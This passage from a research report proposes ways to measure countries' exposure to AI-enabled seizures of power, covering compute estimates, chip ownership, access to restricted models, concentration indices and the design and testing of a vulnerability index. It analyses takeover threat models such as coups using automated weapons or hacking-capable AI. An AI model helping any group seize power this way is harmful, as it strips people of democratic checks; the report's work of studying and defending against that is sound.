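Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, does estimate how much computing power countries have. Its *Trends in AI supercomputers* puts 75 percent of the recorded performance in the United States and 15 percent in China as of March 2025, but the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. If it covers 15 percent, the recorded American machines make up about 11 percent of the world's performance (0.75 × 0.15). The American share of the world total is also 75 percent only if the unrecorded machines are distributed across countries in the same way as the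 recorded ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque, so the two distributions probably differ.

A newer Epoch AI database covers individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then count the cooling units outside each building. The heat that these units can remove indicates how much power the computers use. The number of chips is then roughly

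chips = power for computing / (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 allows for memory, networking and other equipment. If a site supplies 100 megawatts to its computers and each chip draws 1,000 watts, it can power about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI converts the chip count into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. It thinks four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

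The database covered an estimated 46 percent of global AI capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Small sites are easy to miss, and some buildings have no visible cooling equipment to count.

Customs records give a broader picture, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China made itself. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the chips, but many are weaker models, so counting chips would make its share of capacity look almost twice as large.

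| Dataset | Measures | United States | China | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud map | Regions with AI chips | No capacity share | No capacity share | About 30% of the public cloud, and all other clusters |
| AI supercomputers | Performance, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 80–90% |
| AI data centres | Capacity of each site, December 2026 | Most of the sites | 3 of about 60 sites in July | About 54% (21–70%) |
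| Chip imports | Capacity added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | No published estimate |

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, so the true total would be about 1.5 times the figure in a dataset that missed all of them. Some of these chips may have come through Malaysia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in technical methods of checking where a chip is. Regulators want these methods for enforcing export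 controls, but the results would also improve estimates of each country's computing power.

Even a perfect map of where chips are located would not show who uses them remotely. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, notes in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the people export controls are meant to stop can still "dial in remotely" to chips in Malaysia or elsewhere.

### Who owns the chips, and who can give the owners orders?

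Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance fell from 60 percent in 2019 to 20 percent in 2025.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so it understates the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent the vast majority of their chips. According to Epoch AI, Google rents out much of its capacity or uses it for other purposes, so Google's total overstates what Google DeepMind uses. Researchers need figures for both ownership and use, because the user decides what the chips do unless the owner cuts off access, which could happen in a political crisis.

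Legal power is harder to count. Governments can claim authority over a data centre on their territory, or over the company that runs it if that company is one of their nationals. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, American companies operated 27 percent, which made up 56 percent of the investment. Domestic companies ran 11 percent of the total by value.

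Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that the United States hosts 54 percent of the world's computing capacity. If American companies ran 48 percent of the rest, the American government could claim authority over about 76 percent (54 + 0.48 × 46). This figure is probably too high, because the dataset has little information on China. But the dataset doesn't list an operator for 36 percent of the investment, and some of those operators may be American.

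A legal claim is also weaker than control, because the government needs the company to cooperate or must be able to force it to. Some governments try to reduce their dependence by buying "sovereign" AI services from the large companies they already depend on. These services offer more domestic control over equipment and data but often only change the form of the dependence, according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

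### Who may use the best models?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and in 2025 neither list included China or Russia. A researcher could turn the lists into a yes-or-no measure for every country, but it would be crude. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever those companies operated.

Being on the list also no longer guarantees full access. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. One country might have a million Fable users and no Mythos users, while another has a dozen Mythos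 users inside its intelligence service. A better measure would count approved organisations by country and type, but only the developers can do this at present.

The leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so for a while the most capable AI in the world is available only to some of their staff and perhaps a few partners. The length of that period is the most relevant number for judging the risk of a takeover by a company, but outsiders can rarely calculate it, because they would need to know when staff first used each model as well as when it was released.

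Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long an ability can stay scarce. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, but that is an average over many tests, and the lag in one dangerous skill could be longer. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, or see what they do with it. Users still need enough chips to run the model, so a poor country's opposition may gain less from it than the army does.

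### Access by a faction

National totals cannot show whether a small group has the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Suppose two countries each have 50 organisations that can use a restricted model. In one, they include the courts, the electoral commission, several parties and rival newspapers. In the other, all 50 report to the president's office. The second country is in more danger, but a simple count would score them the same.

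A standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three companies have 60, 30 and 10 percent of a country's AI capacity, H is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. A monopoly scores 1. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same H, which here is about 2.2.

The index treats the companies as independent. If one official can direct the two largest, perhaps through emergency powers or because relatives run them, they are effectively one company with a 90 percent share. H then rises from 0.46 to 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82, although ownership of the chips has not changed. If a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the official could direct both companies, the expected value of H is halfway between 0.46 and 0.82, or 0.64.

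The same problem arises with the five big American technology companies. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Among these five, H is about 0.24, roughly the same as for four companies with equal shares. If a president could direct all five, H would be 1. The value of H therefore depends much more on the law, and on whether executives would obey, than on the number of chips.

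The index also doesn't measure how capable each company's models are. A company with 10 percent of the chips might have the only model able to break into a defended network. Researchers should first group together everyone who answers to the same person, then calculate the index separately for chip owners, chip users and people with permission to use the strongest models.

### Months behind the frontier

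The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with 10 percent of world capacity that bought no more chips would have about 3 percent a year later. A fixed threshold for computing power would become outdated just as quickly. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents was about 0.5 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025, but will be about 0.05 percent two years later if growth continues.

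Counting chips misses some of the growth in computing power. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw chip capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of chip capacity did about 1.8 times as much work. The share of world capacity covered by the data centre database also changes. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that it was about 27 percent in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave 44 percent by mid-September. An increase like that could raise recorded capacity by about 60 percent without any new chips, and a forecaster might mistake it for a building boom.

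Measuring how many months a country or group is behind the frontier avoids some of these problems. For computing power, the lag is

lag = doubling time × log₂(frontier capacity / own capacity)

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. Colossus 2 is 14.3 times as large, a difference of about 3.8 doublings. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, so Horinger is about 27 months behind. Its capacity roughly matches that of the largest site in August 2024.

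For models, a group's lag is the time since the best model anywhere first matched the best one the group can use. Suppose a president's staff have an unreleased model at the frontier, while the public can use models three months behind it and the country's opposition parties rely on open models eight months behind. These gaps between groups are more useful to a forecaster than the country's rank.

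Measuring access as a lag in months behind the frontier has two weaknesses. Outsiders cannot see unreleased models, so the true frontier is further ahead than it looks. The lag also doesn't show whether a model has specific dangerous abilities. A model that can reliably control a fleet of armed drones remains dangerous even if it is two years behind. An index should therefore combine the lag with tests of specific abilities, and update both at least twice a year.

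### Does wide access make a takeover less likely?

If many groups have similar AI, none can exploit a monopoly, and defenders can find the same security flaws as attackers. But wide access also lets more groups attempt disruption, and a small group with an AI model that is good at hacking may no longer need many skilled accomplices.

An invented example shows where the two arguments conflict. Suppose one group has exclusive access, a 1 percent chance a year of attempting a takeover, and a 50 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. The annual risk is 0.5 percent. Now suppose 100 groups have access, each with the same 1 percent chance of trying, so there is one attempt a year on average. The annual risk falls to about 0.2 percent if well-equipped defenders cut each attempt's chance of success to 0.2 percent, but rises to about 2 percent if they cut it only to 2 percent. Wide access makes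 a takeover less likely only if it reduces the chance of success by a larger factor than it increases the number of attempts.

Whether wide access to AI helps or hinders coup plotters probably depends on the ability. Wide access to strategic advice should mostly hinder them, because rivals can use it to anticipate a plot. Hacking is more worrying, since defenders have to protect every important system while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Failed attempts could also do political damage. For example, an attack that shuts down a power grid gives nobody control of the state, but it could give a president a pretext for a self-coup.

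One compromise is to give defenders access first. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited an earlier Mythos model to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing. The programme gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase time to find and fix security flaws with the model before similar models spread, but it also left a private company to decide who deserved protection. For each restricted model, researchers could record how many months earlier the defenders got access, who chose them, and whether they included courts, electoral commissions and opposition parties as well as large companies.

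## How would a country index of vulnerability be built and tested?

Researchers could combine measures of AI access, government reliance on AI and checks on power into an index that ranks countries by their exposure to an AI-enabled seizure of power. The scores would not be probabilities. Researchers could build a rough version with existing methods, but the ranking would depend heavily on how they combined the measures, and they could test it only indirectly until some such seizures have happened.

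Unlike a well-calibrated forecast, an index score implies no particular frequency of coups. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60 percent chance of a coup, and a country at 0.6 is not necessarily twice as exposed as one at 0.3. An exposed country may go decades without a coup because nobody tries to take power.

### From a concept to a score

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out the usual steps for building an index, starting with a definition of what it measures. Vulnerability could mean how far a small group would get if it tried to seize power in a country and used AI in place of people's cooperation. This definition leaves out motive, which a forecast would need. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets a much higher threshold, counting a risk as extreme only if it involves the lasting and severe disempowerment of most people in the world.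 An index built on that threshold would mainly cover the few countries with leading AI, and would exclude cases such as a small state's president using drones to close parliament.

The next step is to select indicators. The handbook advises starting from what the concept requires, not from what data exist, and warns against mixing inputs with results. A government's AI budget is an input, while the number of agencies that could not work without AI is a result, and only the second shows dependence. Indicators should also account for size, because a thousand armed drones matter more in a country with 5,000 soldiers than in one with 500,000. A drone indicator should therefore compare the number of drones with the number of people who could resist them.

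Some data will be missing, and how to treat the gaps depends on why they exist. Researchers can often estimate values that are missing at random, but they can't safely do so when the value itself affects whether it is missing, as it would if governments hid their most dangerous systems. The OECD handbook notes that no statistical test can detect this pattern.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) presents an index of how accountable and inclusive AI developers are, and shows one way to report missing data. It gives one score based on the known indicators, another that credits a developer only for documented practices, and the share of indicators that are known. Suppose a country has ten indicators of danger, and the six known ones average 0.7. The known-only score is 0.7, and counting each unknown as zero gives 0.42. Zero is the cautious choice when high scores are good. In an index of vulnerability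 high scores are bad, so counting unknowns as zero would let a country lower its score by withholding data. The cautious choice is to count each unknown as 1, which gives 0.82. The index should show the whole range, from 0.42 to 0.82.

Indicators in different units need a common scale. A popular method is min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, as in the United Nations' scores for online services. Extreme values can distort the results: if three countries have 100, 15 and 1 units of computing power, their scaled scores are 1, 0.14 and 0, so the second country looks almost as weak as the third. Taking logarithms before scaling gives 1, 0.59 and 0. Choosing between raw values and logarithms means deciding how much danger each extra unit of computing power adds.

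Weights also involve judgement. In the handbook's example, an index of technology in 23 countries, South Korea came fifth with equal weights but second when experts set the weights by comparing indicators in pairs. Equal weights can also unintentionally favour the topic with more indicators. If researchers have ten indicators of checks on power and two of AI access, and weight all twelve equally, checks on power make up 83 percent of the score.

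Most index makers combine the indicators with an arithmetic mean, which lets a high value make up for low ones. In the OECD handbook's example, a country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same arithmetic mean as a country with four values of 6. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four values, is 2.14 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one.

The last step in building the score is to repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices and see which countries change rank. Researchers can drop an indicator, fill gaps differently, change the weights or combine the parts by another rule. A rank that stays between 8th and 11th in every version is fairly robust, but one that runs from 5th to 40th depends more on the researchers' choices than on the data.

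### The CORDA pilot

The closest existing index comes from CORDA, a student group whose call for applications, *CORDA Democracy Preservation Fellowship open until Monday, 30.03*, lists preventing AI-enabled coups among its topics. In 2026 CORDA released a pilot index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. The group chose the countries for their geographical and political variety. It used 117 indicators, 29 on AI and 88 on the health of democracy, and sorted them into five drivers.

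| Driver | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|
| Economic inequality | Workers lose jobs, and governments that live off AI revenue depend less on taxpayers |
| Information environment | Synthetic content and targeted propaganda mislead citizens |
| Elite defection | Winner-take-all wealth breaks up the existing elite |
| State capacity erosion | AI develops faster than governments can regulate it, and technology firms exploit the gap |
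| Polarization | Social media algorithms amplify outrage |

The team followed the OECD steps, with min-max scaling and a 30 percent limit on missing data. They filled gaps by interpolation only where they judged the data to be missing at random. If a country still lacked an indicator, they left that indicator out of the country's average without penalty. The final score is the simple mean of the five drivers, and a higher score means a country is less vulnerable.

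Scores ranged from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and the ten highest-scoring countries were all liberal democracies. Polarization was the lowest-scoring of the five drivers in every country in the top two thirds of the ranking, mainly because those countries scored so high on the other four. Polarization scores differed by only 32.3 points across the 27 countries, compared with about 60 for each of the other drivers, so its low scores do not show that those countries are unusually polarized. In the bottom third, economic inequality and state capacity lowered scores the most.

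The team also found that the polarization indicators fit together less well than those for the other drivers, and they plan to regroup the indicators based on such statistical findings. That would be risky with the current sample of 27 countries, because the new groups could easily reflect chance patterns. The OECD handbook advises against this kind of analysis when there are few countries relative to indicators, and CORDA has more than four indicators for every country.

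Changing the methods for filling data gaps, scaling indicators or weighting them hardly ever altered CORDA's ranking, but replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean did. The geometric mean gives more influence to a country's weakest driver, so New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th because its polarization score was weak relative to its other scores.

CORDA's team included the democracy indicators so that an autocracy would score worse than a democracy with the same AI capability. They reasoned that power concentrates more easily in autocracies, so even basic AI might be dangerous there. The evidence so far is weak, because it comes from a conversation about unpublished case studies.

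*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that the features that enable authoritarianism, including centralised data, gaps in oversight and overreliance on automation, "do not map neatly to regime type". CORDA's claim that regime type changes how dangerous AI is could also be true, since the same system might do more harm where courts are weaker. But CORDA's index can't provide evidence for this claim, because its makers built the difference into the scores. A simple mean also expresses the claim poorly, because it takes the same number of points off an autocracy's score whether the country has advanced AI or none.

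The pilot leaves out the use of AI inside the executive branch, which is the most serious gap for anyone worried about self-coups. Its state capacity driver covers governments that fail to keep up with AI companies, but not governments that replace officials with AI systems that answer to the president. CORDA's team want to add this, but say it is hard to measure because so much depends on how a government deploys the systems. Until they do, Denmark's score of 86.2 is little evidence of whether one office could use the Danish state's software against its opponents.

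Good AI policy can't fill that gap. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), which reviewed developments in 2024, ranks AI policies and practices in 80 countries. South Korea was among its five leaders, although President Yoon sent soldiers to the National Assembly in 2024.

### A candidate design

An index aimed at seizures of power could have three parts, each running from 0 (safest) to 1 (most dangerous).

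*Capability within reach* measures what a small group could do with the AI it can use or command. It would draw on data about access to restricted models, computing power and automated weapons. Frontier models should not get most of the weight, because *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that the features that enable authoritarianism do not necessarily require advanced or accurate AI. A central database and mediocre software may be enough to find a government's opponents.

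*State reliance* measures how much of the country's force and administration depends on AI. If soldiers and civil servants still do nearly all the work, controlling the AI gives a group little control over the state.

*Weakness of checks* measures how poorly equipped courts, legislatures, auditors and other institutions are to stop a seizure of power. The obvious source for most of these data is V-Dem, which covers more than 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, with ratings by over 4,200 scholars and other experts. Researchers would have to add measures of checks on AI itself, such as whether anyone outside the leader's control can shut a system down.

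These parts should produce separate scores for different kinds of plotter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists three groups that might use an automated army to seize power: a country's enemies, people at the companies that build the systems, and leaders in office. An index of domestic seizures would leave out foreign enemies and add the country's own officers. Keeping the scores separate has a precedent in International IDEA (2026), which uses 155 indicators to measure different aspects of democracy in 174 countries but does not combine them into a single index.

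| Part | Military coup | Self-coup | Seizure by a private actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability within reach | Automated weapons that a few officers could use alone | Systems that the leader can direct without approval | A company's lead over everyone else's models |
| State reliance | Share of the army's force that is automated | Share of policing and administration that AI carries out | Share of government systems that depend on one supplier |
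| Weakness of checks | Whether other commanders or civilians can stop the weapons | Whether courts, parliament or officials can block the leader | Whether outsiders can inspect the company's models and cut it off |

The same fact can raise one score and lower another. Suppose the president can ground every military drone at once, and nobody can overrule that decision. This power is a strong check on rebellious officers, so the score for weakness of checks might be 0.2 for a military coup. But it doesn't constrain the president, so the score for a self-coup might be 0.9. Averaging the two gives 0.55, which is too high for a military coup and too low for a self-coup.

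### Strong AI with strong checks, or middling on both?

Once researchers have the three parts for one kind of plotter, they have to combine them, and the rule they choose can determine which of two countries looks more exposed.

| | Capability within reach | State reliance | Weakness of checks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
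| Country B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose country A scores 0.9 for the power of its AI, 0.9 for its dependence on AI and, because its checks are strong, only 0.1 for the weakness of its checks. Country B scores in the middle on all three. The arithmetic mean ranks A as more vulnerable, while the geometric mean, which for A is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, ranks B as more vulnerable.

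The arithmetic mean gives the weakness of checks a third of the weight, so reducing it by 0.3 lowers the score by 0.1, whether the army is fully automated or has no AI. Even perfect checks would leave A at 0.60, still above B. Anyone who uses this rule assumes that strong courts can only partly offset dangerous AI.

The geometric mean reflects the assumption that a seizure needs all three parts at once. If one is nearly absent, the score is low even if the others are high, and perfect checks would bring A's score to zero. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre applies similar reasoning in its INFORM Risk index of humanitarian crises, where a country that is not exposed to a hazard faces no risk from it, however severe it is.

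For seizures of power the geometric mean seems closer to the truth, because a group with excellent AI still fails if other people can stop it. But a low score that depends on strong checks lasts only as long as the checks do. If a leader packed A's courts and the weakness of checks rose to 0.5, A's score would rise from 0.43 to 0.74. B would need years of buying and installing AI to become as exposed. An index that uses the geometric mean should therefore show the three parts beside the total. It should also set a minimum for each part so that no country scores zero.

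The direction of the scale matters as much as the rule. CORDA gives high scores to safe countries. On such a scale A's three parts become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and their geometric mean is 0.21, compared with 0.50 for B, so A is now clearly the more vulnerable country under the same rule. With a geometric mean, one strong defence can make a country look safe on a scale of danger, while one serious weakness can make it look vulnerable on a scale of safety, as happened to New Zealand. Index makers should decide which of these effects matches their view of vulnerability before they choose a formula.

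### Testing an index without outcomes

There is no record yet of AI-enabled seizures of power to compare the scores with, but researchers can still look for evidence that the index is wrong.

Index makers could start by asking experts which of two countries is more vulnerable and comparing the answers with the index. The countries in each pair should have similar democracy scores, since otherwise the experts and the index could agree just by rating democracies as safer. Agreement on at least 60 of 100 such pairs would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time. It would still be only modest evidence that the index is accurate, because the experts may have learned the same theories that the index makers used.

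Checking an index against other indices has a similar weakness. Cebotari and colleagues compared three lists of fragile states and found that they largely agreed on the extreme cases but less on the rest. An index of vulnerability might likewise pass this test just by identifying countries that everyone already worries about.

Past self-coups offer a stronger test of one part of the index, the weakness of checks. Researchers could calculate it for every country in each year since 1950 and see whether it was high before the 147 self-coups on Goldsmith's list. They would have to guard against hindsight, because an expert who today rates a country's courts as they were in 1991 may know that its president closed parliament in 1992. The test would not show whether the two AI parts work, because they were close to zero in almost all of those years.

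The same history could help choose between the two means, with presidential guards again standing in for automated forces. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary country-years have a self-coup, and either a personal guard or weak checks alone raises the rate to 2 percent. Countries with both should then have a rate of 3 percent if the effects add, or 4 percent if they multiply. In 1,000 country-years with both conditions, that would mean 30 or 40 self-coups, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance, so the test would only hint at which rule is right.

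Near misses would be better evidence about AI itself, but whether they are reported depends on a country's openness. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), which uses a database of AI incidents, points out that a country with no recorded incidents may have had some that never became public. Researchers should therefore compare countries with similar press freedom and auditing, and check whether those with higher scores report more near misses.

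Simulated exercises can test assumptions that no dataset covers. One group could play a president who wants to close parliament, while others play generals, judges, engineers and company executives. The organisers would run the exercise several times with different players, changing one feature of the country at a time, such as whether a judge can ground the police drones. If the judge's power made no difference, it should count for less in the index. Players do not risk prison or death, so their choices are weak evidence of what real officers would do. Technical drills avoid that problem by testing whether an official who is supposed to be able to stop a system can do so, and measuring how many minutes it takes.

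Uncertainty ranges show how reliable a ranking is. Suppose the weakness of checks in country A could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely, and all the other scores in the example are exact. Under the geometric mean, A is more exposed than B only if the true value is above about 0.154, which has a 23 percent chance. Under the arithmetic mean, A is always more exposed. If researchers simulate the ranking many times and use each mean in half of the runs, A ranks above B in about 61 percent of them. They should publish that percentage instead of simply stating that A ranks above B.

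Finally, the makers can fix their predictions in advance by publishing the weights, the formula and a list of the most exposed countries, then leaving all three unchanged for several years. Elected leaders have recently attempted about 1.5 self-coups a year, so five years might bring eight. If the list names a fifth of the countries with elected leaders, a random list of the same length would include one or two of the eight on average, and five or more only about 1 percent of the time. A plain democracy index would probably also beat a random list, so the makers should register its predictions alongside their own.

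An outside audit can catch errors before any of these results arrive. The developers of INFORM Risk invited the Joint Research Centre to examine their data and the statistical soundness of their index. Auditors can check whether one indicator dominates the total or whether a small change in the data reorders the countries, but they can't tell whether the theory behind an index is right.

### Precision, double counting and gaming

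A score such as 86.2 suggests far more accuracy than anyone has. It is an accurate average of the indicators, but a different choice of indicators or formula can move a country by many places. Index makers can instead publish broad bands, such as low, moderate and high exposure, with a range for each country. As with V-Dem's regime categories, a country near a boundary can cross it after a trivial revision, but the range shows when a country is that close.

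Another objection is that the index would mostly repeat existing democracy scores. Three quarters of CORDA's indicators are about democracy, and the top and bottom of its ranking closely resemble those of a democracy index. If an index of vulnerability had a correlation of 0.95 with V-Dem's scores, those scores would account for 90 percent of its variation (0.95 squared), and governments would have little reason to collect the AI data.

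Correlation alone doesn't prove an indicator is redundant. The OECD handbook gives the example of firms' internet use and website ownership, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 but might still describe different things. The candidate design limits double counting by using democracy scores only for the weakness of checks. To find out what the AI parts add, researchers could compare countries with nearly the same democracy score. If the AI parts don't separate those countries in a way that experts, near misses or exercises support, the index isn't worth maintaining.

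Governments would also have reasons to game the scores, especially if investors or aid donors used them. The easiest method is to pass a law and not enforce it. The geometric mean makes this worse because a given cut lowers the total most when it is made to the part that is already lowest. If country A created a new oversight board on paper and its weakness of checks fell from 0.10 to 0.05, its total would drop from 0.43 to 0.34. Cutting its reliance on AI by the same amount, from 0.90 to 0.85, would be much harder and would lower the total only to 0.42. Setting a minimum value for each part limits this effect. Index makers can also give credit only for checks that have worked in practice, for example when a court has blocked a leader's order or a drill has shown that a shutdown switch works.

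Secrecy is harder to handle, because armies and intelligence services have legitimate reasons to hide what their systems can do. Counting every unknown as dangerous would put pressure on governments to disclose, but it would also make a cautious democracy look as dangerous as a secretive dictatorship. Reporting a range of scores avoids assuming that unknowns are either dangerous or safe, but it makes the ranking less precise. Some countries' ranges would be so wide that the index should not rank them. A parliamentary committee with access to classified information could fill in the same questionnaire and use the result privately.

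### Who should see the scores?

Plotters might read the index too. A national score would tell them little, since a general already knows who commands the drones, but the details behind it are more sensitive. The names of the officials who must approve an attack, or of the supplier whose software runs most of the police, would show a plotter whom to bribe and what to hack. Researchers can publish the method and the three parts but keep facts about individual systems confidential, just as security researchers often withhold details of unfixed flaws.

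Leaders could misuse the scores more easily than plotters could. A president whose country scores high for military coup risk could cite the score as a reason to purge officers and put every automated unit under the presidential office, which would make a self-coup easier. Publishing the military coup and self-coup scores side by side would let journalists and legislators see this danger, though a president could still quote only the convenient score. This is another reason not to combine the two into a single total.

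Cebotari and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their coup model could help monitor fragile countries, but they withheld the names of high-risk countries that had not had a coup. Their 2025 paper also withholds the names, but it directs readers to three public sources of conflict forecasts, one of which updates its risk estimates for more than 180 countries every month. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Measuring Democracy at Risk* presents a public annual index of countries' vulnerability to election violence.

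The IMF has more to lose than these organisations. It lends to many of the governments it would be ranking and relies on them for data. Investors might also treat a high score from the IMF as a reason to sell a country's bonds, which would hurt growth and could make a coup more likely. Newspapers would probably report the top of the list as a prediction, even though an index of vulnerability gives no probability and should be less controversial than a coup forecast. A university or an independent foundation is therefore a better publisher than a lender.

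If scores are withheld, outsiders can't check them. A publisher who thinks immediate release is too dangerous could give the full scores to auditors and post a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the scores. The publisher would release the file after five years, and no government would have faced an alarming headline in the meantime. Readers could then confirm that the file was the original and compare the scores with what had happened.
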